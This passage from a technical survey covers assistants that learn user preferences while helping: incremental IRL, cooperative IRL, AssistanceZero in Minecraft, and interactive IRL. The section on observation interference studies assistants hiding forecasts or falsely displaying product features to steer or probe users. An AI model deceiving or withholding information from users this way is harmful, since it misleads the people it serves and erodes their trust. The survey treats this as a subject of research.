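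Their method matches feature expectations, like the maximum-entropy methods described earlier, and also works when part of the user's route is hidden. Within a session, it alternates between two steps. It uses the current reward weights to estimate what the user did out of sight, and then finds the weights that best match the completed record. To avoid going through all the old data again, it keeps a running average,

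$$\hat\phi^{\,1:i} = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,\hat\phi^{\,1:i-1} + \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}}\,\hat\phi^{\,i},$$

where $\hat\phi^{\,i}$ contains the average features of the new session and $n$ counts the recorded trajectories. If the umbrella user carried the umbrella on 40% of the first 100 mornings and 30% of the next 10, the new average is 39.1%.

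If nothing is hidden, the incremental method gives exactly the average over all the data. If something is hidden, the old average still contains guesses the observer made with its earlier weights. Reprocessing the whole record would correct those guesses, but the incremental method only dilutes them.

Arora and colleagues prove a limit on the error when nothing is hidden. With $K$ features and $n$ trajectories, the learned weights explain the data almost as well as the true ones, with a difference in log-likelihood of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

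$$1 - 2K\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}{2K^2}\right).$$

When some of the data is hidden, the limit becomes $\varepsilon + 2K\varepsilon_s$, where $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from sampling the missing parts, and the probability of failure rises. These guarantees are weak in practice. With six features and a discount factor of 0.9, guaranteeing an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 3.9 million trajectories. The guarantees also cover only how well the weights explain the data, not how close they are to the true weights.

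In a simulated experiment, a robot watches two guards patrol a hallway and must reach a goal without either guard spotting it. Each guard can see three grid cells ahead. The robot has a fixed viewpoint and sees only part of the patrol. It uses these observations to infer the weights of six features, which describe whether a guard keeps moving and which part of the hallway it is in. It then predicts the guards' movements and chooses when to go.

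With enough data, the incremental method was about as accurate as a batch version that processed everything at once, and it was up to four times faster. Speed mattered because the robot had limited time. At low visibility, the batch version ran out of time in more than half of the runs, while the incremental version rarely did. When the robot could see the whole patrol, it reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs with the incremental method and in no more than 40% with the batch version. The batch version timed out in only 10% of those runs, so timeouts don't fully explain the difference, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

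The robot's success, like the pursuer's in the maze, measures how well it could predict the guards and doesn't show how well it could serve them. The running average also gives old and new behaviour equal weight. If the umbrella user's preferences changed after 1,000 mornings, the new behaviour would take another 1,000 to make up half of the average. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's observer would have stopped using the old behaviour after 500.

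## How an assistant acts while it is still learning the preferences

The observers that learned online in the last section used what they learned to reach their own goals, such as slipping past the guards. An assistant tries to earn reward for the user without yet knowing what that reward is. It has to act while it is still learning, because it could have packed the umbrella on any morning it spends only watching.

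### One belief about the world, the preferences and the user

The assistant may be uncertain about three things: the state of the world $s$, the user's reward function $R$, and the user's internal state $m$, such as a belief about the weather or a place in a plan. It can treat all three as the hidden state of a single POMDP and keep a joint belief $b(s,R,m)$. If it takes action $a_A$ and receives signal $z_A$, the interactive POMDP's update becomes

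$$b'(s',R,m') \propto \sum_{s,m} b(s,R,m) \sum_{a} P(a \mid R,m)\,T(s,a_A,a,s')\,O_A(s',a_A,a,z_A) \sum_{z} O(s',a_A,a,z)\,\big[m \xrightarrow{a,z} m'\big].$$

Here $a$ and $z$ are the user's action and signal. The reward function doesn't change between steps, so a candidate $R$ gains probability only if it predicts what the assistant sees better than the other candidates.

Suppose the assistant thinks $L = 2$ and $L = 5$ are equally likely. The chance of rain is 30%, and a user with $\beta = 2$ reads the 80%-accurate forecast in private. The assistant then sees the user pick up the umbrella. This raises the probability of $L = 5$ from 0.50 to 0.61, the probability that the forecast was for rain from 0.38 to 0.70, and the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.47. The assistant could use the new probability of rain, for example to decide whether to close the windows, even while it is still unsure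 about $L$.

The value of a belief is

$$V(b) = \max_{a_A}\Big[\bar R(b,a_A) + \gamma \sum_{z_A} P(z_A \mid b,a_A)\,V(b')\Big],$$

where $\bar R(b,a_A)$ is the user's expected reward, averaged over everything the assistant is unsure about. The first term measures help now. The second includes the benefit of learning, because a better-informed belief leads to better help later. Boutilier's equation for choosing questions has the same structure, but his system could only either ask or decide. An assistant can learn from what the user does while it helps, and it can also stand back and watch.

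### Four designs compared

Suppose the chance of rain is 40% every morning and the user is perfectly consistent. The assistant gives $L = 2$ a probability of 0.6 and $L = 5$ a probability of 0.4. It can pack the umbrella, leave it at home, or let the user decide, which means a loss of 0.3 for the user in time and attention. The user accepts whatever the assistant decides, so the assistant learns about $L$ only when it lets the user decide.

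Packing the umbrella loses 1. Leaving it loses 0.8 if $L = 2$ and 2 if $L = 5$, or 1.28 on average. If the assistant lets the user decide, the user makes the right choice and loses 0.88 on average, plus the 0.3 for deciding. That choice also reveals $L$, so the assistant can keep the average loss at 0.88 from then on.

| Design | First morning | Expected loss over 2 mornings | Expected loss over 10 mornings |
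|---|---|---|---|
| Infer first: watch for five mornings, then act | Stand back | 2.36 | 10.30 |
| Act on the most probable $L$ | Leave it at home | 2.56 | 12.80 |
| Act on the average $L$ | Pack | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Plan with the whole distribution | Pack if there are 2 mornings, stand back if there are 10 | 2.00 | 9.10 |

Standing back on the first morning loses 0.18 compared with packing but gains 0.12 on each later morning, so it is worthwhile if at least two more mornings follow. An assistant that acts on the most probable $L$ or the average $L$ ignores this gain from learning, although Ramachandran and Amir proved that the average $L$ is the best single number for one decision.

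If the model of the user is right, planning can't do worse than the other designs, because their policies are among those it compares. Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning in 2020. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning can. Shah and colleagues also showed that finding the best assistant for a fixed model of the user amounts to solving a POMDP.

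Inferring the rewards first and acting later is still common. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, Hussein, Begum and Petrik infer a reward function for a robot meant to teach children to return a greeting. They infer it from recorded sessions in which a person controlled the robot, and then plan with it. They also tried three hand-written reward functions, whose policies matched the demonstrator's choices 75%, 85% and 91% of the time. An assistant that stops learning before it acts can't correct errors like these.

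Robots that share control with a person have often acted on a single best guess of the person's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) describes earlier methods that blend the person's commands with a policy for the most likely goal, and give that policy more weight when confidence in the prediction is higher. The paper's own method plans over all the possible goals.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

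Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, study the case in which the assistant is unsure only about the user's goal. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal $g$ from a known list. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does. The two take turns, and the assistant can always do nothing. When the user takes action $a$ in state $s$, the belief update is

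$$P(g \mid \text{history}, a) \propto P(g \mid \text{history})\;\pi(a \mid s,g).$$

The user's policy $\pi$ need not be optimal. The assistant starts by assuming softmax choice, then adjusts its model of $\pi$ to fit the user's recorded actions. It uses the model's predictions of behaviour to infer the user's goal, which is a simple kind of reward function.

Fern and colleagues prove that even this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody has an efficient method for solving such problems. The proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until it is too late to help, and such users are unusual in everyday tasks.

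The result is much better for assistants whose wrong guesses do no harm, such as one that holds open a door the user can ignore. Of the goals still possible, the assistant finds those that each action would suit, and offers the action whose goals have the largest total prior probability. Each time the user turns down an offer, the total probability of the goals still possible falls by at least half. With 226 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore guess wrong at most seven times per episode.

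For other tasks, Fern and colleagues use an approximation called $Q_{\text{MDP}}$. The program solves an ordinary MDP for each goal, which gives the long-run value $Q_g(s,a_A)$ of each of the assistant's actions if $g$ is the goal. It then picks the action with the highest average,

$$\sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s,a_A).$$

This approximation treats the assistant as if it will know the goal after one step, so it gives no value to learning the goal. In the umbrella example, an assistant using it packs the umbrella on all ten mornings. Fern and colleagues expect it to do little harm when users reveal their goals anyway by pursuing them. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses the same approximation with a sample of possible goals and policies.

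A variant that needs less computation replaces $Q_g$ with a rollout, a simulation in which the assistant acts once and the user finishes alone. Twelve graduate students tested both versions in two computer games. In one, they crossed a grid to fetch something while the assistant opened doors. In the other, they cooked one of eight recipes while the assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients. The baseline is the fewest actions a user could have taken to finish without help.

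| Game | Method | Fewest actions without help | User's actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doors | $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ with a fixed model of the user | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollouts with a fixed model of the user | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ with a fixed model of the user | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. With simulated users, searching three steps ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but choosing each action took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. Searching ahead made no significant difference in the kitchen.

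Fern and colleagues also used 810 records of people opening and saving files on a computer. The assistant suggested three of 226 folders and revised its suggestions as the user navigated. A simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for an existing program that made one prediction from past use. The standard Windows suggestion took 2.6 clicks. The improvement came partly from revising the suggestions and partly from including folders the user had never opened.

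### Treating the user as a partner

In Fern and colleagues' model, the user is part of the environment and does not consider what the assistant is learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the user a second player. In CIRL, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, $R(s,a,a_A;\theta)$. The person knows the parameters $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a prior distribution over them. A solution is a pair of policies that together earn the most reward on average.

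Their example involves making office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot starts with every $\theta$ equally likely. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At that point it has nothing more to learn, so its best choice is the one worth the most at the average $\theta$ in its belief.

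Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected such behaviour would conclude that $\theta$ was below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1, but the robot infers that $\theta$ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. One of each is the better choice whenever

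$$1 + 50 \;\geq\; 92(1-\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + 50 \;\geq\; 92\,\theta,$$

which puts $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

An ordinary IRL method would misread the person's choice, because it assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. CIRL avoids this mistake only if the person and the robot settle on compatible policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy.

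Finding the best pair of policies provably reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden state combines the world and $\theta$. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But each action in this POMDP specifies what the robot does and what the person would do for every possible $\theta$. In a cooking task with two ingredients and six possible recipes, where each player adds one ingredient or nothing, there are $3^6 \times 3 = 2{,}187$ actions.

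Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to the robot's own three actions. Their program plans backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it has already worked out the robot's later responses. Because the person knows $\theta$, the program can calculate the person's best action for each $\theta$ and skip the others. It can instead model the person's choice with softmax, so the person doesn't have to be perfectly rational.

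| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding ingredients makes the problem harder to solve. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. For larger problems, Malik and colleagues adapted two approximate methods. One plans only for a sample of possible beliefs, and the other searches a tree of simulated futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted tree search earned an average of 0.63 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.43 for the original, though the results varied a lot.

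They also compared CIRL with a robot that assumes the person cooks as if alone. In simulations with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the other pair failed up to half the time. A CIRL person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need, instead of with bread, which both meals need. The advantage disappears if the person doesn't cooperate in this way. When the simulated person cooked as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time, and about 40% if the person also made mistakes. (The next section looks at how people's behaviour changes around an assistant.)

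Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version in which the user and assistant meet repeatedly and have to learn their policies along the way. The user's preference can change every round. The assistant sees the user's action, responds, and then sees the reward they both received, which is more feedback than the umbrella assistant gets. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions each for the user and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies to choose from.

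Their algorithms run efficiently, and over a long run they earn at least about 63% ($1-1/e$) of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The user has to follow an algorithm too, and must change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

### Learning from requested actions and disagreements

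An assistant can also interrupt its work to ask what it should do. Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, developed this approach for a speech-controlled wheelchair. The wheelchair often misrecognizes commands, so it has to decide whether to act on a command or ask the user to clarify. They argue that people find it easier to name the right action on the spot than to assign values to hypothetical situations.

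Their program knows everything about the POMDP except the rewards, which it scales to lie between 0 and 1. It gives each reward a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over that range, and then:

1. Draws 20 reward functions and finds a policy for each.
2. Asks the user or an operator for the right action, takes it, and updates its belief about the state.
3. Picks out the reward functions whose policies would have chosen the same action, and shifts the beta distributions towards their rewards. The shift is larger for states that the program thinks more likely.
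4. Every 1,000 steps, replaces the three least likely reward functions with new ones.

Seven people gave the wheelchair 263 spoken commands. The learning experiments used these recordings, but a POMDP with known rewards supplied the right actions, so the program wasn't learning those seven people's preferences. It was also given the rewards for right and wrong actions in advance and learned only the penalties for three kinds of clarifying question. Its choices matched the POMDP's increasingly often over 50,000 steps, but on no more than about 160 steps in every 1,000. Atrash and Pineau blame the low agreement on the small amount of data and a poor prior. Like Choi and Kim, they judge the learned rewards by the behaviour those rewards produce.

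In Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, the planner proposes an action first and learns when the user objects. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\phi_A$ in the planner. If the user would rather take action $a$ than the planner's action $a_A$, the program looks for the nearest weights that would justify it:

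$$\min_{\phi}\; \lVert \phi - \phi_A \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_\phi(b,a) \geq Q_\phi(b,a_A).$$

In their example, a planner assigns two people to repair heating and cooling systems at three sites. Leaving a fault too long carries a penalty of 250 at the first site and 125 at each of the others. The planner sends both people to the first site, but a hypothetical user suggests splitting them up. The program infers that this user gives the first site's penalty about 70% of the weight the planner gives it. It tells the user this in case the user has forgotten how important that site is. Kraske and colleagues haven't tested this on people.

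The method changes its estimate by the smallest amount that explains the disagreement, so the change will often be too small. Suppose an assistant assumes $L = 5$ and packs the umbrella at a 30% chance of rain, but the user takes it out again. With $k$ fixed at 1, the nearest value of $L$ that justifies this is 3.33, even if the user's true $L$ is 2. The method also assumes that the user and the planner have the same beliefs. If the user took the umbrella out because they had seen a better forecast, the assistant would wrongly lower its estimate of $L$.

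### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. The assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

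They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns what to do directly from rewards. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong, so the assistant mainly learned to do nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. A neural network uses everything the user and the assistant have done so far to predict which type of block belongs at each location, so it doesn't have to list whole houses. It also predicts the user's next action. A tree search uses both predictions to compare possible actions, and the network learns from the results.

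Training the assistant requires a simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. In three minutes, people finished 25% of a house. Models that only maximized reward finished about 80% and predicted people's actions badly. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 8% to 10%. The best model searched for good actions but favoured those a person would likely take, and it finished 26%.

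They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that don't infer a goal. One predicts what the user will do next and does it when it is confident enough, like a program that completes code. The other starts from the same predictions and learns to imitate an expert human assistant. With the simulated user, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | House built by the assistant |
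|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the user's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with human participants, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. On average, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human assistant's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the similar ones itself.

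These results support planning with a distribution over goals, at least when a designer can supply realistic examples. The network had learned from a large set of houses what people tend to build. The participants also had a blueprint of the house, so the assistant had to infer a specific, assigned goal rather than a lasting preference such as how much the user minds rain.

### When the user is uncertain too

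The Minecraft players could see the whole building site, and Fern and colleagues' users could see the whole grid. *NOPA* (2023), which describes a method for assistants in the home, notes that work on unknown goals commonly assumes that both parties see the full state of the world. Under this assumption, the assistant doesn't have to reason about the user's beliefs and planning takes much less computation, but users like the one with the private forecast are excluded.

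A few methods do model part of the user's internal state. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant knows neither the user's rewards nor their biases. It can only give advice, which the user is free to ignore, so it has to predict how each possible user would respond. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) helps users with limited memory and can do nothing, suggest an action, or remind the user of something. A reminder corrects the user's belief and leaves the decision to them. For the umbrella user, the assistant would read out the forecast instead of packing the umbrella. Hearing the forecast helps the user whatever the value of $L$.

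*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) is about users who are still learning what they like. Such a user may try something to see whether they enjoy it, so an assistant that treats every choice as a sign of preference will misunderstand them.

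## How the observer changes the behaviour it learns from

An assistant that helps while it learns can change how strongly the user's behaviour indicates their preferences. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, the user chooses by softmax with $\beta = 2$, and the observer thinks $L = 2$ and $L = 5$ are equally likely. With the usual inconvenience of $k = 1$, seeing the user carry the umbrella one morning raises the probability of $L = 5$ to 0.70. If the assistant puts the umbrella by the door, $k$ falls to 0.2. A user with $L = 5$ then carries it on 93% of mornings and a user with $L = 2$ on 69%, so the same observation should raise the probability only to $0.93/(0.93+0.69)$, or about 0.57, but an observer that still assumes $k = 1$ would raise it to 0.70.

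More data makes this mistake worse. Suppose the user has $L = 2$ and carries the umbrella on seven of the next ten mornings, which is typical now that it is by the door. An observer that allows for the move lowers the probability of $L = 5$ to 0.08, while one that ignores the move raises it to 0.96. Moving the umbrella also reduces how much the observer learns about $L$ each morning, from an average of about 0.13 bits to about 0.07, because both kinds of user tend to take an umbrella that is within reach.

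Changes like this are interaction effects. An assistant can change the user's options, as it did here, or the user's information, for example by withholding the forecast. It can give the user a reason to teach it or to hide things from it. It can also change the preferences themselves.

### An assistant that designs the user's environment

An assistant that keeps track of how it changes the options can learn faster than one that only watches. Suppose it can set $k$ each morning by choosing where to leave the umbrella, and knows how inconvenient each place is. The user is perfectly consistent, believes the chance of rain is 30%, and has an $L$ between 1.58 and 10.33. The assistant tries $k = 1.79$, and the user, whose $L$ is 5, goes without the umbrella. It then tries 1.13 and 1.46, and the user carries the umbrella both times. After three mornings, the assistant knows that $L$ is between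 4.87 and 5.97.

Amin and Singh prove a similar result for whole reward functions. An observer that can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments to learn as much about the rewards as behaviour can reveal. Their observer sets up each environment from outside. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study an assistant that creates the environment by acting in it, such as one that unlocks doors in a maze while the user heads for a target. The two share the user's reward function, but only the user knows it. Both see the full state of the world and know how actions change it, so the user's beliefs play no part. In each episode:

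1. The assistant commits to a policy $\pi_A$.
2. The user sees that policy and responds with a policy $\pi$.
3. The assistant observes either all of $\pi$ or a single trajectory.

Once the assistant has committed, the user faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

$$T_{\pi_A}(s,a,s') = \sum_{a_A} \pi_A(a_A \mid s)\,T(s,a_A,a,s').$$

Each response is therefore a demonstration in a different environment with the same rewards, and the assistant can apply Ng and Russell's test to it. Let $T_{\pi_A,\pi}$ be the table of transition probabilities when both follow their policies, and $T_{\pi_A,a}$ the table when the user takes action $a$ instead. A reward function $R$ that assigns a value to each state is feasible, meaning that it makes the user's response optimal, exactly when

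$$\big(T_{\pi_A,\pi} - T_{\pi_A,a}\big)\big(I-\gamma T_{\pi_A,\pi}\big)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

The product of the last two factors is the long-run value of each state. The first factor compares where the user's choice leads with where $a$ would lead. The inequality must hold in every state. Each new episode adds inequalities, and $R$ must satisfy all of them.

In principle, one episode can be enough to identify the user's rewards. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the user responds optimally and the assistant can produce any transition probabilities, some policy for the assistant has an optimal response that fits only the true rewards, apart from rescaled versions and constant functions, which always fit. Their proof constructs an environment where the user is indifferent between two actions in every state but one. The equivalent in the umbrella example is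 to set $k = 1.5$ on two mornings. If a perfectly consistent user carries the umbrella on only one of them, they must be indifferent, so $L$ is exactly 5.

The assistant would have to suspect that $L$ is 5 before it could choose 1.5, so the result is more useful for checking a guess than for finding $L$. The check also works only if the user breaks each tie in a particular direction, and a user with $L = 5$ could equally well carry the umbrella on both mornings. Also, few assistants could create whatever environment they wanted.

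The practical algorithm needs less control. In each episode, it finds a reward function that satisfies all the inequalities so far, commits to the assistant's half of the best joint policy for those rewards, and adds the inequalities from the user's response. The regret of an episode is the reward the pair lose because the assistant didn't commit to the best policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret falls to zero with probability 1 if:

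- the assistant sees the user's complete policy after each episode
- the user responds optimally and breaks ties at random
- whenever a wrong reward function would lead the pair to a worse joint policy, the user has an optimal response that the wrong function can't explain.

The last assumption is the strongest. Suppose the assistant wrongly thinks the target is in the west and opens only western doors. If everything the user does among those doors is consistent with both the true target and the wrong one, the assistant never discovers its mistake. The proof also doesn't show how fast the regret falls, so it might take a long time.

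One test of the approach used a cart in a 7×7 grid with three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. The user steers the cart, and at each step the assistant unlocks two of the four doors around it. Another test used random MDPs with 200 states and four actions for each agent. The baseline was an ordinary IRL observer that saw only how the user responded to the assistant's first, randomly chosen policy.

With an optimal user and complete policies, the interactive assistant had much lower regret after only a few episodes. This was expected because an observer that already knows a user's whole policy in one environment learns nothing by seeing it again. A second test was fairer to the ordinary observer. The users chose by softmax with $\beta = 10$, and both observers kept receiving new trajectories of only about ten steps. More trajectories from the same environment helped, but trajectories from new environments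 helped much more.

Planning is harder with a softmax user than with an optimal one, for whom the assistant can commit to its half of the best joint policy. With a softmax user, there may be no commitment that is best from every starting state. This rules out the standard method of working backwards from later decisions, so Kleine Büning and colleagues use approximations. Their user also has to know the assistant's policy before acting. They leave for future work the case where the user learns the policy only by watching the assistant.

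### When the user and the observer want different things

A self-driving car has to work out where a pedestrian is going while it takes its own passenger somewhere else. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the learner and the user to have any reward functions. The learner observes its own rewards but not the user's, and both again act on the full state.

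Mao and colleagues' method solves one problem inside another. In the inner problem, the learner treats its current parameters $\theta_A$ as its own rewards, plays its part of the resulting joint policy, and records what the user does. It then looks for the user parameters $\theta_U$ that make those actions most probable. In the outer problem, it adjusts $\theta_A$ so that the joint policy earns it more actual reward. The learner estimates its own reward function, even though it can already observe it, because the method is meant to derive both policies from a single game between two reward functions. Policies learned separately might not fit any such game.

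The outer adjustment must account for the interaction effect, because changing $\theta_A$ also changes the estimate of $\theta_U$. An exact calculation requires second derivatives, and the computation grows with the square of the trajectory length. Mao and colleagues instead shift all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the results, so the computation grows only linearly with the length.

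They prove that after $K$ rounds the average squared gradient of the outer problem is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The learner therefore approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may only be a local optimum. If the user's reward is a weighted sum of features, the gap in total reward between the inferred user policy and the real one shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The analysis requires very smooth reward models. It also treats the inner problem as convex, which may not hold for a flexible model such as a neural network.

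The experiments used simulated users in four environments. These are the learner's average rewards:

| Environment | Both reward functions known | Mao and colleagues | Assumes a shared reward function | IRL without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft II | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot and person navigating | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
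| Security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The new method comes within 5% of a learner that knows both reward functions. Assuming a shared reward function works only in StarCraft, where the two sides share one. In the deception game, two agents try to stop an adversary from finding out which of two landmarks is the target, and the simpler methods score higher than the learner with full knowledge. Mao and colleagues count those higher scores as failures to match that learner. The adversary in the evaluation follows the policy that the learner inferred for it, so a learner can score higher by inferring an opponent that is easier to beat. For the same reason, the table doesn't directly show how well each learner would do against the real user.

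### Hiding information from the user

An assistant can influence a user's choice by moving an umbrella, which changes how much effort an option takes, or by hiding a forecast, which changes what the user believes about the options. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extend cooperative IRL to a user and an assistant who each see only part of the world. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by dropping details or adding noise.

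Even an assistant that fully shares the user's goals sometimes has to interfere. In one example, a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions work with the rest of the system but cannot tell the programmer. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, and every optimal pair of policies for the programmer and assistant includes such a deletion.

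A programmer who knows this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, taking into account what a user who knows the policy could infer. They prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids this kind of interference. A user who knows the assistant's policy can also keep well-calibrated beliefs about the world even when the assistant hides things, though they may be less certain. An assistant without private information never needs to interfere. For example, if it shares the user's goal and is installing software with logging off, it does best to turn logging on so the user can see whether the installation failed.

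The assistant's deletions also limit what it can learn. The programmer's choice shows that they prefer one version to the others on the shortened list, but the assistant learns nothing from that choice about the versions they never saw.

An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees in order to learn their preferences. Suppose a user choosing between two computers for a job cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only slightly about who made its main processor. If neither computer is built for graphics processors, the user's choice would reveal only the slight preference when the display is accurate. If the assistant falsely shows one of them as built for graphics processors, the choice reveals the strong preference, which the assistant will need when it schedules later jobs.

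The umbrella assistant could do something similar by hiding a forecast of dry weather. A user who reads the forecast thinks the chance of rain is 9.7% and will probably go without the umbrella whether $L$ is 2 or 5. Seeing the user do so lowers the assistant's probability that $L = 5$ only from 0.50 to 0.47. If the assistant hides the forecast, the user still thinks the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying the umbrella then raises the assistant's probability to 0.70, and going without it lowers it to 0.28. But a user with $L = 5$ now carries the umbrella 73% of the time instead of 26%, on what will probably be a dry day, and loses an extra 0.24 on average. Hiding the forecast also works only if the user doesn't notice, because someone who knew that the assistant hid only forecasts of dry weather would treat a missing forecast as a dry one.

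Emmons and colleagues prove that this kind of interference is unnecessary if the user and the assistant can send each other messages freely. They add that messages take time and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. They argue that asking before every job would be tiresome, although a single question about graphics processors might cover many jobs.

Their third reason for interference comes from softmax mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects it to be worth 4. With $\beta = 1$, the average result is

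$$\text{summary: } \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac12\cdot\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}} \approx 3.86.$$

The manual does slightly worse because it sometimes reveals that the options are nearly tied. But on the economists' interpretation of softmax, picking the "worse" setting isn't a mistake, and hiding the size of the difference only makes it harder for users to weigh their own reasons.

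In a simulation, the user picks one of five products. The user sees one half of each product's value, and the assistant sees the other half for some of the products and can hide any product. The simulated user chooses by softmax among the visible products and doesn't consider why others are missing. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was best to hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also wastes what the user knows about it. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was for the assistant to make the choice itself by hiding four of the five products.

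An assistant that did this would learn nothing about the user's preferences. Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell the user when it is hiding something and let the user override that choice. They haven't tested their results on people.

### Users who teach and users who conceal

Users can respond to being observed by choosing what the observer sees. In cooperative IRL, the user who made one paperclip and one staple gave up a little reward to make their preferences clearer. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) studies a teacher who always acts optimally but picks the situations to demonstrate. For instance, an umbrella user with $L = 5$ could invite the assistant to watch on a morning with a 21% chance of rain, when they carry the umbrella, and on another with a 19% chance, when they don't. From those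 two choices, the assistant can infer that $L$ is between 4.76 and 5.26.

The learner in their model uses maximum causal entropy IRL and updates its weights after every demonstration:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta_t\big(\mu_{\text{demo}} - \mu(\pi_t)\big).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{demo}}$ is the feature counts of the demonstration, $\mu(\pi_t)$ is the feature expectations of the learner's current policy from the same starting point, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The teacher knows this rule and the learner's current weights, and picks the demonstration that brings those weights closest to a target.

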